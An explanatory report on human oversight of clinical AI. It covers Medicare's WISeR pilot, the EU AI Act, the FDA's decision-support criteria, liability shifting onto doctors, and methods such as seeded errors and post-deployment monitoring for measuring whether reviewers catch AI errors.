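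Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March 2026 about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. One company, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, and CMS required it to submit a corrective action plan. But Parker Poe (2026) notes that the findings against Virtix concerned timeliness, not the accuracy of its AI. Checking how quickly a company answers doesn't test whether its clinicians would notice a wrong recommendation.

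The Senate voted along party lines in July to keep the WISeR pilot (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026). In its first six months, WISeR reduced spinal steroid injections by 15.0% and the other treatments by 19.5%, relative to states outside the pilot, according to a study covered in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, who co-wrote the study, said it can't yet show whether the care patients didn't get was wasteful or necessary. To find out, independent doctors would have to review random samples of the denials, including those nobody appealed, and of the treatments doctors never requested because of the new rules.

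## Legal duties and liability

Unlike Arizona's insurance law, the main rules for clinical AI seldom specify how a reviewing doctor should reach her decision. They direct companies to build software that a doctor could check, and they set out what kind of person should check it in a hospital. If the doctor misses an error and a patient is harmed, her liability depends on malpractice law.

### The EU AI Act

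The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect this group to include most clinical AI, such as image readers, decision-support software and triage algorithms. Regulators will be able to fine an organisation up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules.

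Two articles deal with human review. Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that developed the system. Under the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
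- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator. These monitoring duties may protect patients from drift better than the individual reviewer can.

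Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual for a law in that it names a psychological tendency, automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for reducing this bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. Providers must enable awareness of the bias, but awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice still affected the AI-trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

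If an organisation uses AI to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 of the Act generally requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require two people to verify an AI diagnosis.

#### The dates after the Omnibus

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. The new date for AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit checks, is 2 December 2027. The hospital's duties follow the same two dates, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* shows. Guides written before the amendment, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, still give August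 2026.

Cobalt explains that the rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes substantially after the relevant date, and the amendment doesn't define "substantially". In 2032, a hospital could therefore still be using an image reader that never had to meet Article 14.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also weakens a general duty to train staff. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but they now have to take measures to support that knowledge. Article 26 still requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems. However, the Commission can now limit some of the Act's requirements where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection, so the duties could change again before 2028.

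Hospitals may need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation helps decide whether the FDA regulates the software at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it reads them:

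1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

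Software that fails any one of the four criteria is a device. The thyroid tool fails the first because it analyses ultrasound images, so it is a device no matter how carefully the endocrinologist checks it. The fourth matters most for software that works from a patient's record.

The FDA recommends that developers meet this requirement by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and flag any that are missing. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if it cites the guideline it follows and shows how the patient fits the guideline's criteria, so that the doctor can check the match herself.

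The FDA contrasts this with a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and its users have enough time and training to assess the evidence. But they can't see which parts of the record the program used, how the training cases varied in breast density or ethnicity, or which facts led to the recommendation. The program is therefore a device, even though a doctor makes the final decision.

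The FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, independent review, because the professional probably won't have time to check it. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. The guidance gives two examples that differ only in timing. Software that uses blood pressure, smoking and similar facts to predict a patient's future risk of heart problems can avoid the FDA's device requirements, but software that uses the same facts to predict heart problems in the next 24 hours can't. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the agency had dropped urgency from the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth.

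The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single answer. Such software normally fails the third criterion because it directs the doctor instead of offering options. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that recommends one antibiotic could qualify. Showing only one option spares doctors a list of bad ones, but it also removes a prompt to think, which they need most when the software is wrong that no other option is appropriate.

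Developers had complained that the 2022 version of the guidance asked for too much. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), its disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet", and developers didn't know how much they could keep secret. The current guidance lets them match the level of detail to the user and warns against giving too much. That is sensible because a doctor with half a minute won't read a long technical report, but it also means she can't check what the developer leaves out.

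The FDA takes automation bias seriously, and its guidance warns that urgency makes the bias worse. But the fourth criterion depends on whether the software is intended to let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, not on how often they do. The FDA says developers may need to test usability "in some cases". In its examples of software that qualifies, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence, but that expectation doesn't ensure that a family doctor has the time.

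Human review therefore plays different roles in the two legal systems. The EU requires it alongside other safeguards for high-risk systems, such as risk management and technical documentation. In the United States, merely making review possible can help exempt software from the FDA's device rules, including any examination before sale. If doctors don't check the exempt software, patients are protected by neither human review nor the FDA's device rules.

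### The World Health Organization's position

The World Health Organization (WHO) asks for more than either law but can't enforce its recommendations. Its 2021 guidance, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, holds that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. It also calls for "human warranty", meaning that patients and clinicians help evaluate AI during development and after release. A clinician's approval of each output is only one part of the oversight it recommends.

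WHO also recognises that responsibility can get lost when many people contribute to a system. One solution it considers is to hold everyone who developed or deployed the AI collectively responsible for harm, regardless of who was at fault, rather than only the last person to see the output.

### Whether a signature is enough

Suppose a qualified radiologist signs every AI-drafted report without opening the scan. She has taken the hospital's AI course and has the authority to change any report, and the software has a working override button.

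| Rule | Who must comply | Does her failure to look break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Developer | Probably not, because the duty concerns the software's design |
| EU, Article 26 | Hospital | Not by itself, but it may show that she lacked the necessary support |
| FDA, fourth criterion | Developer | No, because the test is what the software enables her to do |
| WHO guidance | Nobody is legally bound | It defeats the purpose, but there is no penalty |

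The rules exclude some kinds of nominal oversight. A hospital that assigned oversight to an untrained clerk would breach Article 26, and a developer whose software gave no way to reject an output would struggle to comply with Article 14. A regulator could also argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 requires oversight that works. But neither article specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch or requires anyone to count them.

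Neither article mentions time, either. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that a duty to supervise AI isn't meaningful if the professional lacks the time or other means to do it. The "support" in Article 26 could reasonably include time. But it also leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources, so a hospital that gives its radiologist far too many scans could argue that it complied.

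A hospital can easily document a clinician's qualifications, training and right to override the AI, but these records do not show what share of the AI's errors she corrects. If she signs reports without reading them, she may be breaching her professional duties. That would make her responsible for the failure, but it would not make the patient any safer.

### How responsibility moves to the doctor

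In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument has three steps:

1. The policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
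3. The promise of oversight therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, and lets the agencies and companies behind them avoid responsibility.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. This matters in medicine because the FDA's fourth criterion lets a developer benefit from the prospect of review without showing that review catches errors.

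Green wrote about government, and his second step is less certain in medicine because some reviewers do improve on the AI, as the bowel endoscopists in the study by Campagner and colleagues did. This still supports his proposal, since only a test could show that these endoscopists were useful and that the radiologists reading knee scans weren't.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system has an accident, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft they had mainly been supervising. Accounts of the accident focused on the pilots' mistakes, although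 the automation had shaped the situation they faced.

In *The BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues made a similar charge about medicine, arguing that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The approach comes from engineering and appeals partly because it lets health systems introduce AI quickly. In practice, they say, it makes doctors the final guarantors of systems whose workings they can't see.

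Blame can shift to the doctor without anyone lying or breaking a rule. A developer labels its product as decision support and warns that a doctor must confirm each result. The hospital buys it and names a responsible doctor. If the product then misses a bleed and the doctor signs the report, the developer can point to its warning and the hospital to its policy, while the doctor's name is on the mistaken report. In many US states, the learned intermediary doctrine also lets manufacturers of drugs and medical devices meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor.

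Doctors should still be held responsible for carelessness, as when a radiologist has five minutes and a clear image but misses an obvious bleed. The objection from Elish and Toro-Tobon is strongest when the doctor had little real chance to prevent the harm.

### The case for keeping a doctor responsible

Doctors know things about patients that the software doesn't, and a correct prediction may still be a bad reason to act. Tambone and colleagues imagine a child with a complex heart defect who takes several drugs. An AI correctly warns that one of the drugs has a high risk of side effects and suggests changing it. If an equally good alternative exists, changing the drug makes sense. But if this drug keeps the child stable and the alternatives are dangerous, continuing it and monitoring the child closely may be safer. The choice also depends on whether the hospital can provide that monitoring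 and on what the child and parents want.

Making the AI more accurate would not by itself settle that choice. This is a good reason to have a doctor decide, but only if she examines the case. If she approves the AI's suggestion in a few seconds, she adds none of her knowledge of the child.

Patients may also want a responsible person for reasons Price listed that are unrelated to accuracy, such as having someone to explain the decision. Tambone and colleagues accept that an AI can seem empathetic and that talking to it may help patients, but they argue that it can't take professional responsibility or commit itself to a patient in return. A doctor can do both, even if she rarely improves on the AI's diagnosis. A hospital should therefore tell patients that she is there to explain and answer for the decision, and it should not count her as a check on the software unless it has evidence that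 she catches the software's errors.

Someone has to be answerable when treatment goes wrong. An injured patient needs an explanation and perhaps compensation, and software can't provide either. If the developer, the hospital and the doctor could each blame the others, the patient might get nothing. Naming one doctor as responsible at least gives the patient someone to approach first.

But the doctor doesn't have to carry all the responsibility just because she is held responsible first. She can correct one report, whereas the developer can fix the model and the hospital can reduce her workload or stop using the product. If the law puts most of the cost of errors on her, it puts the least pressure on the developer and the hospital, which could prevent more errors than she can.

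Tambone and colleagues suggest asking what anyone could reasonably have demanded of the professional in her circumstances. They compare two clinicians with access to the same validated AI. One has training, support and the information needed to judge its output, while the other lacks the training and support. The law could reasonably expect more of the first, although poor conditions wouldn't automatically excuse the second. This seems fairer than treating every sign-off alike, and it gives hospitals a reason to record how much time and information their reviewers had. Those records would be useful evidence for both sides in a lawsuit.

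### Why a doctor might not override

The risk of blame can also change doctors' decisions. The endocrinologist may be liable if she overrides a correct flag, so following the AI is easier to defend.

The formula behind net benefit shows how this can distort her judgement. Suppose that, after considering the flag and her own examination, she puts the chance of cancer at 5%, and that a biopsy is worthwhile for the patient only if the chance is above 10%. She should override the flag. Among 100 such patients, overriding it would spare 95 a needless biopsy and delay five cancer diagnoses.

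The five patients with cancer might sue her, but few of the other 95 would sue over a biopsy that found nothing. If a missed cancer costs *her* 100 times as much as a needless biopsy, her own threshold *p* is given by

*p* / (1 − *p*) = 1/100

which makes *p* about 1%. For patients whose risk is between 1% and 10%, fear of liability pushes her towards a biopsy that isn't in their interest. These figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever a missed cancer is much worse for the doctor, relative to a needless test, than it is for the patient.

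Liability can also give doctors a reason to overrule the AI. If the tool clears a nodule that worries a doctor, she takes little legal risk by ordering a biopsy anyway. Fear of liability should therefore make doctors less willing to reject a false alarm but more willing to reject a false all-clear. This may help when the AI misses disease, though it would also lead to more needless tests.

Experiments on potential jurors suggest that following an AI's advice can reduce a doctor's legal risk, but that overriding it doesn't. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly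 for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no comparable protection.

In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025), participants judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality, such as a brain bleed. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. This is understandable, since the AI's flag gave the radiologist an extra chance to find it. But people who know how the case ended may forget how many of the tool's other flags were false. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the evidence together, so the results can't show how often doctors would lose in court.

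The pressure to follow AI may grow as the tools improve. Tambone and colleagues point out that doctors face legal risk if they rely uncritically on an opaque system, because doing so can fall below the professional standard. Failing to consider a system that is well validated, widely available and part of normal practice could eventually fall below it too. If that happens, a doctor who overrides an accurate tool will need a better explanation than she does today, even on the rare occasions when the tool is wrong.

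## How oversight can be tested and improved

None of these laws requires a hospital to count the errors its reviewers catch, but a hospital can still count them and try to help reviewers catch more.

### Three records for each case

The basic method is to record three things for a sample of cases: the doctor's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision. The hospital later adds the patient's true condition, for example from a tissue sample or an expert panel. A helpful change is one in which the doctor started out wrong and ended up right, and a harmful change is the reverse. Here are invented figures for 1,000 scans:

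| Doctor's first judgement | AI output | Cases | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 800 | 800 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 2 |

The doctor made 62 helpful changes and 15 harmful ones, which raised her score from 860 to 907. The AI alone scored 900. In the error formula, she corrected 47 of the AI's 100 errors (*d* = 47%) and wrongly changed 40 of its 900 correct outputs (*f* = 4.4%), so her review removed a net of only seven errors.

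These counts treat every error as equal, so someone also has to read the changed cases and judge how much each one mattered.

Override rates are easier to collect, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists them among the measures to monitor after deployment. But as with drug alerts, the rate doesn't show how many overrides were right. Here, 47 of the 87 overrides were right.

An audit that looks only at disagreements would cover 160 of these scans and miss all 40 on which the doctor and the AI were both wrong from the start. A random sample of 100 of the 840 scans on which they agreed would include about five of those 40.

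Recording a first judgement takes time and changes how the doctor works, because she has to make a decision before she sees the AI's advice. A hospital could do this for a few days each month, but the results might not apply to the other days, when she may be less careful.

### Planting known errors

The hypothetical AI made 100 errors in 1,000 scans. A tool that errs once in 100 outputs would make only ten errors in the same number of scans. That is too few to judge the reviewer reliably, and the hospital might never learn of some of them. Hospitals can avoid both problems by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the AI's outputs. Airports similarly insert pictures of fake weapons into baggage X-rays.

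Suppose reviewers miss a share *m* of errors. If the seeded errors are independent of each other, the chance that the reviewers catch all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *m* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Seeded errors, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

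Reviewers who catch all 60 seeded errors could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. If they miss six of the 60, their estimated miss rate is 10%, with a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 20%.

Showing that review is bad takes far fewer seeded errors than showing that it is very good. In the Biro simulation of drafted replies, physicians failed to correct about 70% of errors. Reviewers who miss that many would catch five seeded errors in a row only about once in 400 attempts. A hospital that suspects its oversight is nominal could find out within a week, though showing that its oversight is very good might take months.

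A test that seeds one error per 100 outputs needs 6,000 outputs to include 60 errors. A doctor who reviews 40 outputs a day would take 150 working days to review them all, while a department of ten such doctors would take 15. But the department's result is an average, so it could hide one doctor who signs everything unread.

When a hospital plants errors to test its reviewers, the kinds of errors matter at least as much as the number. Planting sixty wrong doses doesn't measure whether reviewers notice a missing follow-up test. Errors that are too obvious will make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are, so the hospital should copy mistakes its own tool has made.

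Seeding also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. This helps if the hospital seeds permanently, but if it seeds for only one month a year, the miss rate measured that month will probably be lower than the rate in the other eleven.

#### Is it safe to seed live work?

A reviewer who misses a seeded error approves a mistake that the hospital inserted on purpose. If that mistake reaches a patient, the hospital will find it very hard to defend.

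The safest option is to add copies of old, closed cases to the reviewer's list, so that no current patient depends on the answer. This works well for scans but less well for messages and notes, because a doctor may recognise a patient who hasn't visited for a year. For messages and notes, the hospital would have to insert an error into a real draft and have software hold the draft until someone has removed the error. The hold can also fail. If reviewers miss 40 inserted errors and the hold fails once in 100 times, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one error gets through. This method therefore carries some risk, and urgent work such as stroke scans should be excluded.

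Reviewers should know that some cases contain seeded errors, but not which ones, because they would lose trust in the hospital if they discovered secret tests. They should also know how the results will be used. If a low score leads to discipline, doctors will hunt for seeded errors and give less attention to their other work. If most of a department misses the same error, the workload or screen design is a more likely cause than individual carelessness. Reviewing seeded cases also takes time away from patient care, and an ethics committee should weigh that before the hospital starts.

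### Traffic lights

Once a hospital can measure *d* and *f*, it can try to improve them. Making doctors answer first did not protect them in the heart-sound study, so researchers have looked at what else the screen could show.

After their trial of wrong advice, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As before, physicians trained in AI (72 this time) worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. The advice was the same for everyone, but one group was also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived the rating and the light by averaging ratings from three language models from different families.

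Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the nudged physicians 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, scores were 14 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, so the nudge may recover a good part of that loss. But the interval is wide, and the overall score combines cases with and without errors.

The "nudge" was also more than a prompt to pay attention. The traffic light showed physicians three other models' assessments of ChatGPT's recommendation, which gave them a second opinion. Its value depends on whether those models can detect the error. An error that a researcher planted in an otherwise solvable case may be easy to detect. But the other models may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself on a hard case, and then the light would be green. A trial using ChatGPT's natural errors would settle whether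 the light catches them.

### Explanations

Doctors might notice when an AI's reason for an answer was bad if they could see that reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in older patients. Biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

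Heat maps are a crude kind of explanation, but a language model can write out its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

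| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column shows that radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice as often as those who saw almost no explanation. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that showing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors.

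Part of their gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. The format had no significant effect, however, when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They rightly point out that this also discards the cases where AI support made the most difference, but the result leaves the benefit of the explanation itself in doubt.

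These radiologists were far more likely to follow a wrong answer when it came first in a list of alternatives, even though such lists are meant to keep a doctor's mind open. The 80% covers only the cases in which both the first entry and GPT-4's explanation were wrong. When the explanation was right, radiologists still followed the wrong first entry 63% of the time. The first entry was wrong in only seven cases, and step-by-step reasoning was wrong in only four, so the exact percentages could easily change. Evans (2026) describes the wider research on explanations for health professionals as inconclusive about both usefulness and trust. On present evidence, a hospital shouldn't count explanations as a safeguard unless its own reviewers catch more errors with them.

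### Systems that decline to answer

Another approach is selective abstention, in which the system withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong and the doctor reads those cases unaided.

Kabra and colleagues built a program that predicts the error in estimates from two heart-ultrasound models, EchoNet and PanEcho. For each new video, the program finds the most similar past videos by comparing a neural network's internal representations of them. It then uses the AI's errors on those videos to predict the error on the new one. If the predicted error is above a threshold, the program withholds the estimate from the doctor. Hospitals can choose the threshold, and a stricter one leaves fewer but better estimates.

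Averaged over all thresholds, the error in estimates that were not withheld was 5.0 percentage points for EchoNet and 5.2 for PanEcho. With no estimates withheld, the errors were 6.6 and 6.3, though on a slightly different sample. The average includes thresholds that withhold most estimates, so a hospital that wanted an estimate for nine in ten patients would probably see a smaller improvement.

Suppose a tool would be wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans, and it withholds its answers on 200 scans, including 60 of the 100 errors. The error rate among the answers the doctor sees falls from 10% to 5%. On the 200 scans, she has no wrong answer to defer to, but she also loses 140 correct answers, probably on difficult scans. Because errors are rarer in the answers she still sees, she has less reason to look for them.

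Kabra and colleagues used past records, and no clinician took part. Their program also learned from errors at the same hospital where they tested it. A new scanner could cause mistakes unlike any the program had learned from, and the program might accept them with high confidence.

### Silent trials and first use

A silent trial runs a model on current patients without showing anyone its outputs. The Boston study of Epic's second sepsis model worked this way, which kept the model's alerts from influencing the outcomes. A silent trial also lets a hospital count the alerts its staff would have received and check that the data arrive on time and in the right format.

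A silent trial also has no reviewer to measure, so it provides no information about *d* and *f*, even if the model performs excellently. The next step is limited live use, with a few clinicians under close observation.

DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report from that stage, including how often users agreed with the system, what errors occurred, and how easily people learned to use it. A reader can then see whether a disappointing result came from the model, the interface or the users' training. However, a team could follow DECIDE-AI fully and still report that its reviewers caught none of the system's errors. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* lists other guidelines for other kinds of study, such as CONSORT-AI for trials, and cautions that none of them establishes that a study was sound or that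 a tool works.

Many hospitals don't yet do this. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* covers interviews with 27 US health leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed other companies' AI, 92% said they evaluated it, but only 44% of leaders reported having a dedicated testing environment. The leaders also disagreed on what "validation" meant, and some used it to mean checking that the workflow ran properly.

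### After the launch

Checks often stop once a tool is in use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch.

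A mechanism may exist even if a paper doesn't report it, and 12 studies is a small number. Even if they were a random sample, which they probably weren't, finding none in 12 would be compatible with a true share of up to 22%. But the finding is consistent with others. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that Australia's medical regulator found inadequate monitoring in some AI note-taking products and is moving to enforcement.

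The FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because it records individual incidents.

#### Deciding when to act

Monitoring needs rules for what happens when a number moves. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, propose a set for models that developers retrain on new data. After each batch of data, the framework tests the retrained version on a fixed set of patients and works through a list in order:

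1. If performance is below an absolute safety floor, reject the new version.
2. If it is clearly worse than a fixed reference, send it for clinical review.
3. If the incoming data have shifted moderately, approve it with conditions.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm covers the version already in use. If both alarms go off together, the hospital has a failing model and no safe replacement.

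Afdideh and colleagues ran a sepsis model through 11 rounds. In one, sensitivity fell from the reference value of 72.3% to 70.2%, which was still above the safety floor of 65% but low enough to trigger a clinical review. In the last round, they used badly corrupted data and sensitivity fell to 42.8%, so the framework rejected the new version and raised an alarm. The AUC in that round was still 0.91, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

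In the first six rounds, which used ordinary data from one hospital, the framework approved every version. The researchers designed the other five to trigger particular decisions, so those rounds show only that the rules run correctly. The test of real differences between two hospitals is more informative. With batches of 500 patients, the framework detected every change of hospital and raised no false alarms.

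A change in the data isn't always harmful. When data from another hospital first entered training, the new version's sensitivity rose to 80.9%, while its specificity fell. AEGIS can't detect a change in how patients' measurements relate to their disease if the measurements themselves look the same. Its thresholds are only illustrations, and it doesn't measure the reviewer, though a hospital could add *d* and *f* to the list.

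Frequent checks increase the chance of false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Dolin and colleagues therefore want monitoring to use statistically valid tests that need few confirmed diagnoses, which are slow and expensive to get. There is little experience to guide the choice of method. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, call the evidence sparse and heterogeneous.

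#### One model, many tasks

A hospital may use the same language model for discharge summaries, visit notes and instructions to patients. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* for monitoring the ability these tasks share, here summarising, instead of monitoring each task separately. They call this capability-based monitoring.

Suppose each of the three tasks normally produces four reports of missing information a month, and one month each produces seven. For a single task, chance alone would produce seven or more about one month in nine, so nobody would investigate. But the three tasks together produced 21 reports instead of the expected 12, and chance would produce a total that high only about once in 86 months. Kellogg and colleagues describe a similar imagined case in which records too long for the model cause the missing information,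 and one fix helps all three tasks.

Pooling could also hide a fault that affects only one task, so a hospital would still want to check each task separately. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses will probably need their own monitoring and human oversight. They suggest that other language models screen the outputs and people review what those models flag, so someone has to check the screening models as well.

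#### Getting a tool switched off

Detecting a fault helps only if somebody acts on it. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that users' feedback may never reach the people with authority to change a system. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends a defined way to return to an earlier version or to work without AI.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a trial design in which researchers can stop using a sepsis algorithm only for the group of patients it seems to be harming, and keep using it for the rest. Staff must be able to do the work themselves when an algorithm is withdrawn, so Kellogg and colleagues want professionals to practise high-impact tasks regularly without AI.

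### Systems that need little review

Because human review is weak, Price proposes that some systems should work safely whoever uses them. Developers and regulators would then have to assume little or no expert checking when they evaluate those systems. This is a harder test than most tools face now, because the developer couldn't rely on a doctor to catch the remaining errors and would have to test the tool with the nurse or patient who will use it.

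One objection is that a faulty model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of patients before anyone notices, while a poor doctor harms only their own patients. A clinic without experts would also struggle to notice the mistake, because nobody there can supply the correct diagnosis. And some decisions depend on what a patient wants, which accuracy tests don't measure.

These are good reasons to limit what such a system may do, but they don't justify relying on nominal review, because a doctor who approves everything doesn't protect patients from a repeated mistake either. The fair comparison is between the system and the care patients would otherwise get, which in some places is none.

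The sensible place to start is narrow tasks where the system can pass doubtful cases to a person. The MASAI trial offers some support for this, since it used one radiologist instead of two for most mammograms and narrowly met its safety margin. A radiologist still read every scan, so the result supports only reducing human review. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes matching oversight to risk, with later audits for some administrative work and firm checks before diagnostic or treatment decisions take effect.

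The American Medical Association takes a similar position in a nonbinding framework it released in October 2026. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its central principle is that an AI's clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework would assign accountability according to each party's control and ability to prevent harm, so a doctor who had neither would bear less of it.

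In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a private company, renews some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. Under the terms announced at the launch, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software worked alone.

By the same arithmetic as for seeded errors, 250 renewals without a serious mistake would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such mistakes at about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without a serious mistake. Most renewals are also easy, and 250 ordinary requests may include very few dangerous ones, such as those from patients whose kidneys have begun to fail or who have started a drug that interacts with the old one. The state could check how the software handles dangerous requests more quickly by sending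 it simulated patients it should refuse.
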